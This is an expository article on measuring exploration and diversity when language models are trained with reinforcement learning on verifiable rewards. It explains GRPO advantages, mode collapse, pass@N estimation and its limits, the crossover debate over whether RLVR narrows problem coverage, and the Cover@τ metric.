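# Measures of Diversity for Judging Exploration in Reinforcement Learning of Language Models

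## What exploration means when a language model is trained by reinforcement

In reinforcement learning, exploration means trying actions whose value the learner does not yet know, while exploitation means repeating actions that have already worked well. For a language model, an action is a piece of text, such as a proof, a program or a worked answer. Researchers claim that many recent training methods make a model explore more, and they support this claim by measuring the chance of at least one success in many attempts, the share of known solutions a model finds, the number of distinct answers, or the similarity of outputs across a whole set. These measures capture different properties, and which of two models ranks higher can depend on the measure used, partly because of how the models are trained.

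### One training step

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own attempts at problems whose answers a program can check. The starting checkpoint is the model before this training. Researchers call it the base model if it has had only pretraining, the broad first phase in which a model learns to predict text. At each step, the current model makes several attempts at the same problem. Each attempt, including both the reasoning and the final answer, is called a rollout. A program called the verifier checks each rollout by comparing the final answer with the correct one for mathematics, or by running tests for code. Correct rollouts usually earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The update makes better rollouts more probable and worse ones less probable by adjusting the probabilities of their tokens, the words or word fragments that the model generates one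 at a time. The updated model then generates the rollouts for the next step.

"Better" here is relative. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common RLVR algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, scores each rollout against the others drawn for the same problem. The score, or advantage, of rollout *i* is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

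If two of eight rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one is correct, it scores about +2.65. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives extra weight to problems on which nearly all rollouts have the same outcome, as the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out.

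If all eight rollouts are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the problem contributes nothing to the update. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that a growing share of problems had only correct rollouts as training went on, so fewer problems in each batch contributed to the update. DAPO therefore keeps sampling until every problem in the batch has both correct and wrong rollouts. This filter raised accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics test, from 42 to 50 percent when the developers added it on top of their other changes. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) ranks it as the largest contributor to DAPO's accuracy gains over GRPO.

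The all-wrong group matters more for exploration. Reinforcement can strengthen correct reasoning only if the model has already sampled it in a rollout and earned a reward, which is why Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Flexibility Trap*, call exploration a prerequisite for improvement.

### Why probability collects on few outputs

A correct rollout earns the same reward whether the model has produced that solution a thousand times or never before. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) shows that a right-or-wrong reward favors neither a single correct solution nor an even mix of several, so the reward alone does not reduce diversity. Diversity falls because training reinforces the solutions the model happens to sample. A solution with a small early lead is sampled more often, so it is reinforced more and becomes even more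 likely to be sampled.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, put this loop into an equation. They strip the problem down to a learner that chooses directly among whole outcomes and follows the exact gradient of its expected reward. For any two outcomes *i* and *j* with probabilities p_i and p_j,

d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j,

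where a_i is the reward of outcome *i* minus the current average reward. Suppose two correct outcomes have probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, and errors make up the remaining 0.5. The average reward is 0.5, so both correct outcomes have the same advantage, 0.5. The right-hand side is 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05. The likelier outcome gains on the other although the verifier values them equally. Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse onto one outcome is inevitable and that the ratio grows exponentially. Their equation supports the direction more firmly than the speed: as accuracy nears 1, the advantage of a correct outcome shrinks towards zero, and the drift slows with it.

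Penalties for wrong rollouts often have the same effect. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) shows that when an update lowers the probability of a sampled token, it raises the raw score of every alternative in proportion to that alternative's current probability. The most likely token therefore gains most, unless it was the one penalised. Clipping, which GRPO uses to limit how far one update can move a token's probability, also favours tokens that are already likely. In an example from *DAPO* with the usual limit of 20 percent, a token at probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 has a ceiling of 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1.

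Peng and colleagues observed this result in a toy problem, a tree of three steps with four choices at each, where six of the possible sequences earn a reward. GRPO ended up producing only one of the six. Adding a bonus for spreading probability brought back all six, but only 48 percent of the responses were then correct, because the bonus also spread probability onto sequences that earn no reward. d'Aliberti and colleagues found a similar pattern in a language model with three billion parameters. On a graph-colouring problem with six valid colourings, the model grew more accurate under a GRPO variant, but a single colouring came to dominate its answers. Across five kinds of task and three training algorithms, the variety of the model's correct solutions fell in 14 of 15 comparisons.

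The loss is hard to reverse because a solution that has become rare seldom appears in a rollout, and so seldom receives the reinforcement that would restore it. The loss also spreads from one question to another. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) found that training reduced the number of different answers a model tried even on questions it had not yet solved, which supply no update of their own. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) describes a related effect in which easily solved problems dominate the learning signal, and learning from them can lower success on harder ones.

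Reinforcement learning does not necessarily narrow a model's outputs. In *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) found that GRPO reduced token entropy, the average uncertainty of a model's next-token choices, in every run on a small model. They also cite work by Kim and colleagues in which GRPO raised token entropy in two larger models that had already been trained on reasoning. Whether a given run narrowed a model's outputs needs to be measured, and the answer may depend on the model the run started from.

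### Three claims behind "explores more"

Exploration can mean that the model finds successes during training that it would otherwise have missed. The evidence is a running count of the problems it has solved at least once, or of the different answers it has tried. Song and colleagues call this historical exploration.

Exploration can also mean that the finished model solves more problems when given many attempts at each. The usual measure is pass@N (many papers write pass@k), the chance that at least one of N independent attempts is correct, averaged over problems. At large N, it estimates problem coverage, the share of problems solved at least once within the sampling budget. This meaning matters to someone who can run hundreds of attempts and has a way to pick out a correct one.

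Exploration can also mean that the finished model solves the same problem in more ways. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) compares the benefit to that of a chess player who has mastered several openings and so does not depend on one that may fail against a new opponent. Measures of this kind of exploration include solution coverage, which is the share of a problem's known correct solutions that a model finds, counts and entropies of distinct correct outputs, and Vendi scores, which turn the similarities within a set of outputs into an effective number of different ones.

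Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others. Song and colleagues gave a model a bonus for answers it had rarely tried. The bonus consistently helped the model solve more training questions, but it significantly improved results on test questions in only one of their settings. Success at solving problems is even weaker evidence that a model finds varied solutions. When d'Aliberti and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for eight colourings of each of 128 graphs, all 1,024 were valid, so pass@8 was perfect, but each set of eight contained on average only 1.16 different colourings.

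The word "more" also needs a point of comparison. On the hardest problems that Rath and colleagues tested, GRPO beat a rival training method on single attempts, but neither improved on the starting checkpoint, and GRPO was ahead only because its performance had dropped less.

### What counts as different

If ten guests each shake hands once with every other guest, there are 45 handshakes. When a model tries to solve this problem, two rollouts can differ at several levels in how they reach the answer or how they miss it.

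| Level | A pair of rollouts that differ at this level |
|---|---|
| Token | One continues with "So", the other with "Thus" |
| Wording | One explains in full sentences what the other sets out as a list |
| Final answer | One gives 45; the other forgets to halve and gives 90 |
| Equation | One writes 10 × 9 / 2, the other 10! / (8! × 2!) |
| Approach | One counts pairs of guests; the other lets the guests arrive one by one and adds 1 + 2 + … + 9 |

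Methods meant to encourage exploration work at different levels of this table. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) surveys earlier work and lists bonuses for uncertainty over the next token, bonuses for rarely seen final answers, novelty scores from embeddings (vectors that represent texts so that similar texts lie close together), and diversity scores from a separate program that compares meanings. A method can succeed at one level without changing another, as when more uncertainty between "So" and "Thus" adds no new way of counting handshakes.

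Final answers are easy to compare, and Song and colleagues found fewer than 50 distinct ones per question on average, even with a large sampling budget. But if a problem has only one right answer, all the variety in final answers comes from mistakes. A model that starts to answer 90, 100 and 55 counts as more diverse, even though it has become worse at arithmetic. A correct-only measure excludes these mistakes by using only the rollouts that the verifier accepted. When there is only one right answer, those rollouts all share it and can differ only in wording, equations and approaches.

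Differences in approach are closest to what most people mean by different ways of solving a problem, and they are the hardest to identify. Orney and colleagues use a second language model to sort rollouts by strategy, so the count depends on that model's judgment. d'Aliberti and colleagues avoid a judge by building tasks whose verifier also identifies which solution it has received. Their measure takes little compute and is repeatable, but it works only for tasks of that kind. What counts as "different" also varies between those tasks, since it means another valid answer in graph colouring but another series of steps to the same answer in their algebra problems.

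### Variety, balance and disparity

Once we have a rule for sorting outputs into kinds, their diversity has three parts. Variety is the number of kinds, balance is how evenly the outputs are spread over them, and disparity is how different the kinds are from one another. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) takes these parts from Andrew Stirling, who compared notions of diversity across ecology, economics and other fields.

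Suppose a model produces twelve correct solutions to the handshake problem: four count pairs, four add up arrivals, and four extend a pattern found in smaller parties. A second model that uses only two of these approaches, six times each, has less variety. A third that counts pairs ten times and uses each of the other approaches once has the same variety as the first but less balance. A fourth model's solutions all use the formula for pairs, divided evenly among three ways of writing it. If each way of writing the formula counts as a separate kind, this model has the same variety and balance as the first but much less disparity. The same twelve solutions have a variety of one if kinds are defined by approach.

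Measures differ in which of these properties they reflect. A count of distinct answers reflects only variety, while entropy reflects variety and balance. A similarity-based score can reflect all three, so it is harder to tell which property has changed when the score changes. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) addresses this with test collections that vary one property and hold the other two fixed, for example by varying the number of equally large categories from ten to fifty at constant disparity. Work on language models is seldom this careful. Estève and colleagues examined 188 papers that quantify diversity and found about 80 measures under more than 100 names, rarely with a reason for the choice.

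### Pass@N as a stand-in for exploration

Pass@N measures none of the three properties, yet papers on exploration report it most readily. *N-GRPO* (2026) gives pass@16 and pass@32 "to evaluate the exploration potential of the model". *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) infers "exploratory breadth" from ten attempts per problem on a coding benchmark. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes pass@K as diversity or coverage in its main results table. Ni and colleagues, who study language models that can fill in a text in any order, describe it as a measure of how much of the solution space a model covers, but their own analysis counts problems solved. On the coding benchmark HumanEval, the model solved 21.3 percent of the problems within 1,024 attempts only when it wrote from left to right, and 0.6 percent only when it chose its own order. This is good evidence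 about problem coverage, but it does not show how many ways the model could solve any one problem.

In *SPS*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) define exploration as raising the probability of correct reasoning that the base model was unlikely to produce, and they estimate it with pass@128. Their most prominent result is a gain of ten points over GRPO on one competition, or three problems out of thirty. In an appendix, they concede that pass@K is "only an indirect proxy for exploration" and add a direct measure of similarity between rollouts. Average similarity was 88.34 for the base model, 88.18 after GRPO and 86.82 after their own method. The lower similarity after their method gives it modest support. The GRPO result fits less well with their account that GRPO squeezes probability onto a few outputs, since the rollouts were no more alike by this measure after GRPO than before.

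Papers also disagree on how large N should be. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that larger values reward exploration because they credit correct solutions even when they are rare. It stops at 32, however, because it argues that too many attempts let flawed reasoning reach the answer by chance. Orney and colleagues report pass@k, the diversity of the model's outputs and the share of training problems solved as separate results, so that readers can check each claim against its own evidence. Most papers use pass@N to represent all three. Rath and colleagues object that, for any one problem, pass@N depends only on the probability of a correct rollout, not on how that probability is divided among different solutions.

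## Pass@N: how it is computed and what it depends on

Suppose that a model solves a problem on a single attempt with probability p. If its attempts are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so at least one succeeds with probability

pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

The formula supports the objection by Rath and colleagues, because p is the combined probability of all rollouts that the verifier accepts. A model that gives a single correct solution probability 0.3 has the same pass@N, at every N, as a model that divides that 0.3 among six correct solutions.

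A benchmark score averages this quantity over problems, so it also depends on how success rates are distributed across them. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gives three programming problems that its model solves in a single attempt with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The formula gives the following scores for these problems.

| Attempts | p = 0.9 | p = 0.17 | p = 0.005 | Average |
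|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.170 | 0.005 | 0.358 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.845 | 0.049 | 0.631 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.394 | 0.798 |

Most of the rise in pass@N between one attempt and ten comes from the middle problem, and most of the rise between ten and a hundred comes from the hardest. So at large N, the difference between two models' scores depends mainly on problems that at least one of them rarely solves.

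### Estimating it from a finite sample

Researchers do not know p. They draw n rollouts for each problem, count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@N from those two numbers. The obvious method is to put c/n into the formula in place of p. Chen and colleagues show that this plug-in estimate is biased, and they use another:

estimated pass@N = 1 − C(n − c, N) / C(n, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of N rollouts that contain no correct one.

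If two of 16 rollouts are correct and N is 8, there are C(16, 8) = 12,870 ways to choose eight rollouts, and C(14, 8) = 3,003 of them miss both correct ones. The Pass@8 estimate is therefore 1 − 3,003/12,870 = 0.767. The plug-in formula gives a lower value, 1 − (1 − 2/16)^8 = 0.656, because it is equivalent to drawing eight rollouts with replacement, so some draws can repeat a failure already seen.

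The set-based estimate is right on average because any N of the n rollouts are themselves N independent attempts. For example, suppose p is 0.5 and both n and N are 2, so the true pass@2 is 0.75. Exactly one rollout is correct with probability 0.5, and both are correct with probability 0.25. The set-based estimate is 1 in either case and 0 when neither rollout is correct, so it averages 0.75. The plug-in estimate differs only when exactly one rollout is correct, where it is 0.75 instead of 1, which lowers its average to 0.625.

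The estimate is unbiased, but it can still be noisy. When N equals n, there is only one possible set of rollouts, so the estimate for a problem is 1 if any rollout solved it and 0 otherwise. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, one lucky rollout can then raise the score by 3.3 points. Chen and colleagues drew 200 rollouts for values of N up to 100. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* used 1,024 for averages that stop at N = 256. Many papers draw only as many rollouts as their largest N, so their estimates are noisiest at the largest values of N, which claims about exploration usually rely on.

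### From program search to independent samples

The measure comes from research on generating programs. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) translated line-by-line descriptions of programs into C++ and reported the "success rate at B", the share of programs their system got right within B trials. Each trial compiled one candidate program and ran it on test cases. The system succeeded on 44.7 percent of programs with 100 trials, compared with about a quarter when it used only the most probable translation. Chen and colleagues applied the idea to independent samples from a language model and called the measure pass@k. Their model, Codex, solved 28.8 percent of the 164 HumanEval problems with one sample per problem and 70.2 percent with 100.

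Kulal and colleagues searched through candidate programs in order of probability, so every attempt tested a new one. Later work moved to independent samples, which can repeat the same wrong answer many times. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much this repetition lowers pass@2 for a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Pass@2 was 0.57 with ordinary sampling, and would have been 0.76 if the two attempts had been the model's two most probable final answers.

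Sampling settings matter for the same reason. Temperature controls how often unlikely tokens appear. For one of the smaller Codex models, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, because more varied samples help when only one has to succeed. Pass@N therefore measures a model together with its sampling settings, and a higher temperature can raise it without any training.

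Pass@N also depends on someone being able to recognise the correct attempt. A version of Codex with further training produced at least one correct program within 100 samples for 77.5 percent of the problems. When Chen and colleagues instead chose the sample with the highest average token probability, without running the tests, it was correct for 44.5 percent of the problems.

### Training on pass@N

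If pass@N is the result that matters, it seems natural to train on it directly. Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, works out what this would change. Training follows a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises the objective fastest. Differentiating the formula for one problem gives

gradient of pass@N = N(1 − p)^(N−1) × gradient of p.

For any single problem, the gradients of pass@1 and pass@N point in the same direction and differ only in size. With N = 8, the pass@N gradient is about 7.5 times the pass@1 gradient when p, the chance that one sample is correct, is 0.01. The ratio falls to about 3.8 at p = 0.1, 0.06 at p = 0.5, and less than one millionth at p = 0.9. Compared with training on pass@1, training on pass@N therefore gives more weight to problems the model seldom solves and less to those it usually solves. The gradient has no term that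 rewards finding a second way to solve the same problem.

*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* proposes MaxPO, which scores each rollout by averaging the best reward over all groups of K rollouts that include it, then subtracting the same average over groups that leave it out. With eight rollouts and K = 2, each correct rollout scores 0.71 if two are correct but only 0.05 if six are. Ordinary training, which scores a rollout by its reward minus the average reward of the others, gives 0.86 and 0.29. Both methods give all the correct rollouts among the eight the same score, whether they are near copies or use different approaches.

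Yu concludes that pass@N is useful for diagnosis but poorly suited to training. When the success probability p is close to zero, the factor that multiplies the gradient is at its largest, but the estimated gradient itself is usually zero. At p = 0.01, for example, a group of eight rollouts contains a success less than 8 percent of the time, and without one the estimate is zero. When p is close to 1, the factor approaches zero.

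The objective can still be useful despite these limits. All problems share one set of parameters, so giving some of them more weight changes the overall update even though each problem's own direction stays the same. In tests on five mathematics benchmarks, MaxPO trailed or matched GRPO at very small N and overtook it at moderate to large N. It also improved pass@256 over PKPO, an earlier method with the same objective, by 5.2 percent on one model and 2.4 percent on another, because its gradient estimates are less noisy. These are gains in problem coverage, as expected from the formula.

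Yu treats the gap between pass@N and pass@1 as a diagnostic sign of how much diversity a model has left. For one problem, however, that gap is (1 − p) − (1 − p)^N, which again depends only on p. A model that solves the problem every time has a gap of zero, even if it solves it in five different ways.

### How two curves cross

Papers usually plot pass@N against N, with one curve for the starting checkpoint and another for the trained model. Often the trained model leads at small N and the starting checkpoint overtakes it at larger N. This pattern can arise with only two problems, if the starting checkpoint solves each with probability 0.1 and the trained model solves one with probability 0.9 and never solves the other.

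| N | Starting checkpoint | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 0.190 | 0.495 |
| 6 | 0.469 | 0.500 |
| 7 | 0.522 | 0.500 |
| 32 | 0.966 | 0.500 |

The trained model has the higher pass@N up to N = 6 and the lower from N = 7, because its success has become concentrated on fewer problems. The number of solutions per problem doesn't matter here, and the same curves could arise if both models produced only one solution to each problem they can solve. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two-problem datasets of this kind to explain published curves, and infers that training pushed the models' success rates towards 1 on some problems and towards 0 on others.

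A crossing also does not prove that the trained model can no longer solve the second problem. If it still solved that problem with probability 0.01 per attempt, the curves would cross one step later, at N = 8. At N = 128 the trained model would score 0.86 and the starting checkpoint almost exactly 1, but by N = 1,024 both would be close to 1. A curve that stops at 128 attempts therefore doesn't show whether a solution has become rare or has disappeared.

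### The evidence from Yue and colleagues

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made these crossings central to a debate about whether RLVR teaches a model anything new. For mathematics, they compared four base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 at 7B, 14B and 32B, with versions another team had trained with GRPO. They also included two strong public checkpoints, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, as well as two coding models and one that reasons about images. The coding and image models started from checkpoints already trained to follow instructions.

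The main comparisons used a temperature of 0.6 and sampled only from the most likely tokens that together held 95 percent of the probability. Both models in a pair received the same prompt, without worked examples. The number of rollouts for each curve equalled its largest N, usually between 128 and 1,024.

The trained models scored higher at N = 1, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at N = 128. The two strong checkpoints started with a lead of nearly 30 points on AIME 2024 and lost it as N grew. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

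Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already find, but reduces the number of problems it can solve at all. They also checked by hand that some rare correct answers came from sound reasoning. To test whether the trained model's reasoning was new, they measured how probable its responses were under the base model and found them similar to responses the base model was already likely to give. This comparison covered only two problems, so it is much weaker evidence than the curves.

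The results of their most controlled experiment are more mixed than their summary suggests. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH, then tested it on 821 others and on MATH500, an easier set. The base model scored 96.2 percent on MATH500 at N = 256, and all six trained models scored slightly higher. On the 821 Omni-MATH problems, three of the six matched or narrowly beat the base model. The loss relative to the base model appears when training continues, as their figures for GRPO show.

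| Training steps | Omni-MATH, N = 1 | Omni-MATH, N = 256 | MATH500, N = 1 | MATH500, N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The fall from 69.1 to 63.9 is about 43 problems, and it is steady, so it is unlikely to be noise. Most of the gain at N = 1 came in the first 150 steps, while most of the loss at N = 256 came later. The table is therefore better evidence that training for too long reduces problem coverage than that RLVR always does.

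Yue and colleagues also tested whether the trained models did worse only because their sampling had too little randomness. Training had lowered the model's entropy, so they raised its temperature until its entropy matched the base model's at a temperature of 0.6. On AMC23, another competition set, this took a temperature of 0.9 and raised the entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. Pass@N improved a little but stayed below the base model's. They infer that lower entropy explains only part of the loss. Matching average entropy is a limited control, though, because two models with the same average can differ in whether the uncertainty is over strategy or phrasing.

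### Why accuracy can rise while pass@N falls

Dang and colleagues had observed a similar split, mostly during supervised training on worked solutions, before any reinforcement learning. As this training went on, accuracy on one attempt kept improving, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early and then declined. Reinforcement learning afterwards did not reliably reverse the decline. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, a workshop paper from the same group, reports that pass@N failed to recover.

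Their explanation concerns how success varies between problems. Let m be the average chance of failure on one attempt and v the variance of p across problems. They prove that

average pass@N ≤ 1 − (m² + v)^(N/2).

Higher accuracy raises this ceiling by lowering m, while a wider spread between easy and hard problems lowers it by raising v. Their histograms show this spread growing during training, as more problems have success rates near 0 or 1.

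The inequality is exact at N = 2 but becomes looser as N grows. In the two-problem example above, the trained model has m = 0.55 and v of about 0.20. At N = 10 its upper bound is 0.97, but its actual score is 0.50. The starting checkpoint scores 0.65, so ranking the two models by their upper bounds would put them in the wrong order. At large N, the share of problems with p near zero determines the score, and the variance is only a rough guide to that share.

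More usefully, they explain that success polarises because training makes a model settle on one answer per problem. Suppose a model has two problems, and on each it gives the right answer half the time and the same wrong answer the other half. Its pass@1 is 0.5 and its pass@8 is 0.996. If training then makes it always answer one problem correctly and the other wrongly, pass@1 averaged over the two problems is still 0.5, but pass@8 falls to 0.5. The variety that helped before training was in final answers, including wrong ones, and it kept the model from repeating the same mistake on every attempt.

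This loss can be avoided without giving up accuracy. Dang and colleagues averaged the parameters of an early and a late checkpoint, and the resulting model had higher pass@1 and pass@N than the late checkpoint. Raising the temperature helped less, because it reduced the variance between problems but caused more errors overall.

### Replies and counterexamples

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) sets out the main responses to Yue and colleagues. Wen and colleagues argue that RLVR does improve reasoning if an attempt counts only when both its intermediate steps and its answer are correct. Liu and colleagues, whose ProRL method trains for much longer and on more varied tasks, argue that such training lets a model solve problems it previously could not. Wu and colleagues are closer to Yue and colleagues' view and describe RLVR as a conservative reweighting of outputs the base model can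 already produce.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues that the findings of Yue and of ProRL are compatible. It proves, under stated assumptions, that the curves must cross if the losses from training reach the hard problems that the base model solves only occasionally, and that they do not cross otherwise. The disagreement then depends on which problems a particular run damages, and a pair of average curves does not identify them.

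Two other papers examine which problems training makes worse. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) identifies problems where correct rollouts are so rare that a training group often contains none. If each rollout has a 2 percent chance of being correct (p = 0.02), a group of eight contains no correct rollout 85 percent of the time, and the model can settle on a wrong answer before it has seen a right one. The paper therefore objects to encouraging randomness equally on all problems, since easy problems benefit from less randomness while borderline problems need the model's uncertainty preserved.

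*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked which problems a model could solve within 256 attempts during training. Some previously unsolved problems became solvable, but a growing number of others stopped being solvable and offset the gain. The researchers then grouped problems by how many of eight rollouts succeeded, and restricted updates to one group at a time. Updates on the group with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. Updates on groups with more successes could lower it, and the declines tended to grow with the success rate. Yu's gradient helps explain this result, because once p is high, further training on a problem adds almost nothing to its pass@N but still changes parameters that other problems depend on.

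*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains. Its method repeats three steps: sample each training problem up to 256 times to find the limit of what the model can solve, fine-tune the model on a stronger teacher's solutions to 20 problems near that limit, and run GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models and three benchmarks, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the starting checkpoints, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5.

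This is good evidence that a training process containing reinforcement learning can raise pass@N at large N. It is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning alone, because the teacher's solutions added reasoning from outside the model. Yue and colleagues had already found that a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning had a higher pass@N than its base model at every N they tested. Qwen2.5-7B also solved only 17.7 percent of MATH500 on one attempt in this study, compared with 34.5 percent in the tests by Yue and colleagues, so some of the improvement may have come from recovering ability that the base model already had but didn't show under this study's evaluation settings.

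In Cai and colleagues' comparison, ordinary RLVR changed pass@N by an average of −0.5 points, but there were large changes in both directions. At N = 256, Qwen3-8B improved on all three benchmarks, including from 23.3 to 36.7 percent on AIME 2024. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined on all three, including from 73.6 to 55.4 percent on MATH500, so no general rule about RLVR and pass@N fits both models.

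### Problems gained and lost

Pass@256 can stay the same because training changed nothing, or because fifty problems became solvable while fifty others stopped being solvable. Counting gains and losses separately distinguishes these cases. Cai and colleagues report that 538 problems, summed over their five models, were unsolved within 256 attempts before training and 350 afterwards. Of the original 538, 226 became solvable and 312 did not, so the other 38 of the final 350 must be problems that the models could solve before training. These totals are approximate at best. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Cai and colleagues count 86 problems as initially unsolved, but their benchmark percentages imply 53.

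Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) made the same kind of count in *Beyond the Best Guess* to compare reinforcement learning with evolution strategies. An evolution strategy adds random noise to a model's parameters to create variants, scores each one by its reward, and moves the parameters towards the noise that worked best. It never directly adjusts the probability of a particular rollout. Hayes and colleagues sampled Qwen2.5-Math-7B and two trained versions of it under the same settings as Yue and colleagues. They counted a problem as gained if only the trained model ever solved it, and as lost if only the base model did.

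| Benchmark | Evolution strategy: gained | Evolution strategy: lost | Reinforcement learning: gained | Reinforcement learning: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| Olympiad Bench | 56 | 15 | 33 | 49 |
| Minerva | 22 | 6 | 16 | 40 |

Reinforcement learning lost 106 problems in all and gained 52, though the 30 problems of AIME 2024 were too few to reveal the gains. The evolution strategy gained 84 and lost 24. Its accuracy on a single attempt was slightly lower, but the base model did not overtake it at any N that Hayes and colleagues measured. Reinforcement learning's losses also fit Dang and colleagues' account of models committing to wrong answers. On more than a quarter of the lost problems, the entropy of the model's final answers was close to zero, so it was giving the same wrong answer nearly every time.

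Some of these gains and losses are due to chance. If a model's probability p of solving a problem on one attempt is 0.01, it fails all 128 attempts 28 percent of the time. Comparing two sets of 128 attempts from the same model would therefore count such a problem as gained 20 percent of the time and as lost another 20 percent. These chance gains and losses balance out on average, so they can't explain why losses were twice the gains, but they inflate both counts. Sampling the base model a second time and comparing the two samples would show by how much. The comparison between the two training methods is also weaker because the reinforcement-learning model, Oat-Zero, was another team's public checkpoint. Differences in how the two teams trained their models could account for some of the gap.

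## Lucky guesses and rare successes in pass@N

If a model solves a problem once in 1,024 attempts, the problem counts as solved at N = 1,024, whether the model reasoned correctly or guessed. Researchers who study exploration use large N because it reveals rare successes, but some of those successes are guesses.

### Guessing and the number of possible answers

AIME answers are integers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would be right with probability 0.001 per attempt. Within 1,024 attempts it would solve about 64 percent of the problems (1 − 0.999^1024), or about 19 of the 30 on AIME 2024. Its score depends only on N and the number of possible answers.

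| Possible answers | N = 32 | N = 128 | N = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.99% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 | 66% | 99% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 12% | 64% |

A language model may guess better than this if partial reasoning rules out most of the range, or worse if it keeps repeating one wrong answer. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OMEGA, a benchmark of computer-generated mathematics problems. The answers to one set of probability questions take only 30 values, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved every question in the set within 8,192 attempts.

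Guessing is much harder when the verifier runs a program on many inputs. Even if every test had a yes-or-no answer, random outputs would pass 20 tests only about once in a million attempts. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) compared a seven-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of recent competition programming problems. The trained model led by about 10 percent at every N from 1 to 1,024. In a follow-up, *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), the trained model's gain on AIME 2025 shrank from 8.3 percent at N = 8 to 1.2 percent at N = 128, where its gain on LiveCodeBench v6 was still 5 percent. The paper attributes the difference to AIME's small range of answers. That is plausible, but gains also shrink when both models' scores approach 100 percent.

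Other results on code suggest that guessing can't fully explain crossings. Yue and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to pass every test in a coding benchmark by guessing, and they found that base models overtook trained ones on these benchmarks too. But how hard it is to pass by guessing depends on the quality of the tests. *AceReason-Nemotron* describes incorrect programs that passed all the tests in a public training set and then failed the official ones.

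### Cover@τ

Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, a measure that requires some reliability. It is the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of a model's attempts succeed. Cover@0.2, for example, counts only problems that the model solves in at least 20% of its attempts.

Pass@N is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds. To see why, take one problem with success probability p. The derivative of 1 − (1 − τ)^N with respect to τ is N(1 − τ)^(N−1), so

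1 − (1 − p)^N = ∫₀^p N(1 − τ)^(N−1) dτ.

Each threshold τ adds to this integral only if p is at least τ. When we average over problems, the weight at τ is therefore multiplied by the share of problems that reach it, which is Cover@τ:

pass@N = ∫₀¹ N(1 − τ)^(N−1) × Cover@τ dτ.

The weights add up to 1 and are all equal at N = 1, so pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve. As N grows, the weights shift towards small thresholds. Thresholds below 0.01 carry 1 percent of the weight at N = 1, 28 percent at N = 32, 72 percent at N = 128 and more than 99.99 percent at N = 1,024. Pass@1024 is therefore almost entirely a count of problems that the model solves at least occasionally.

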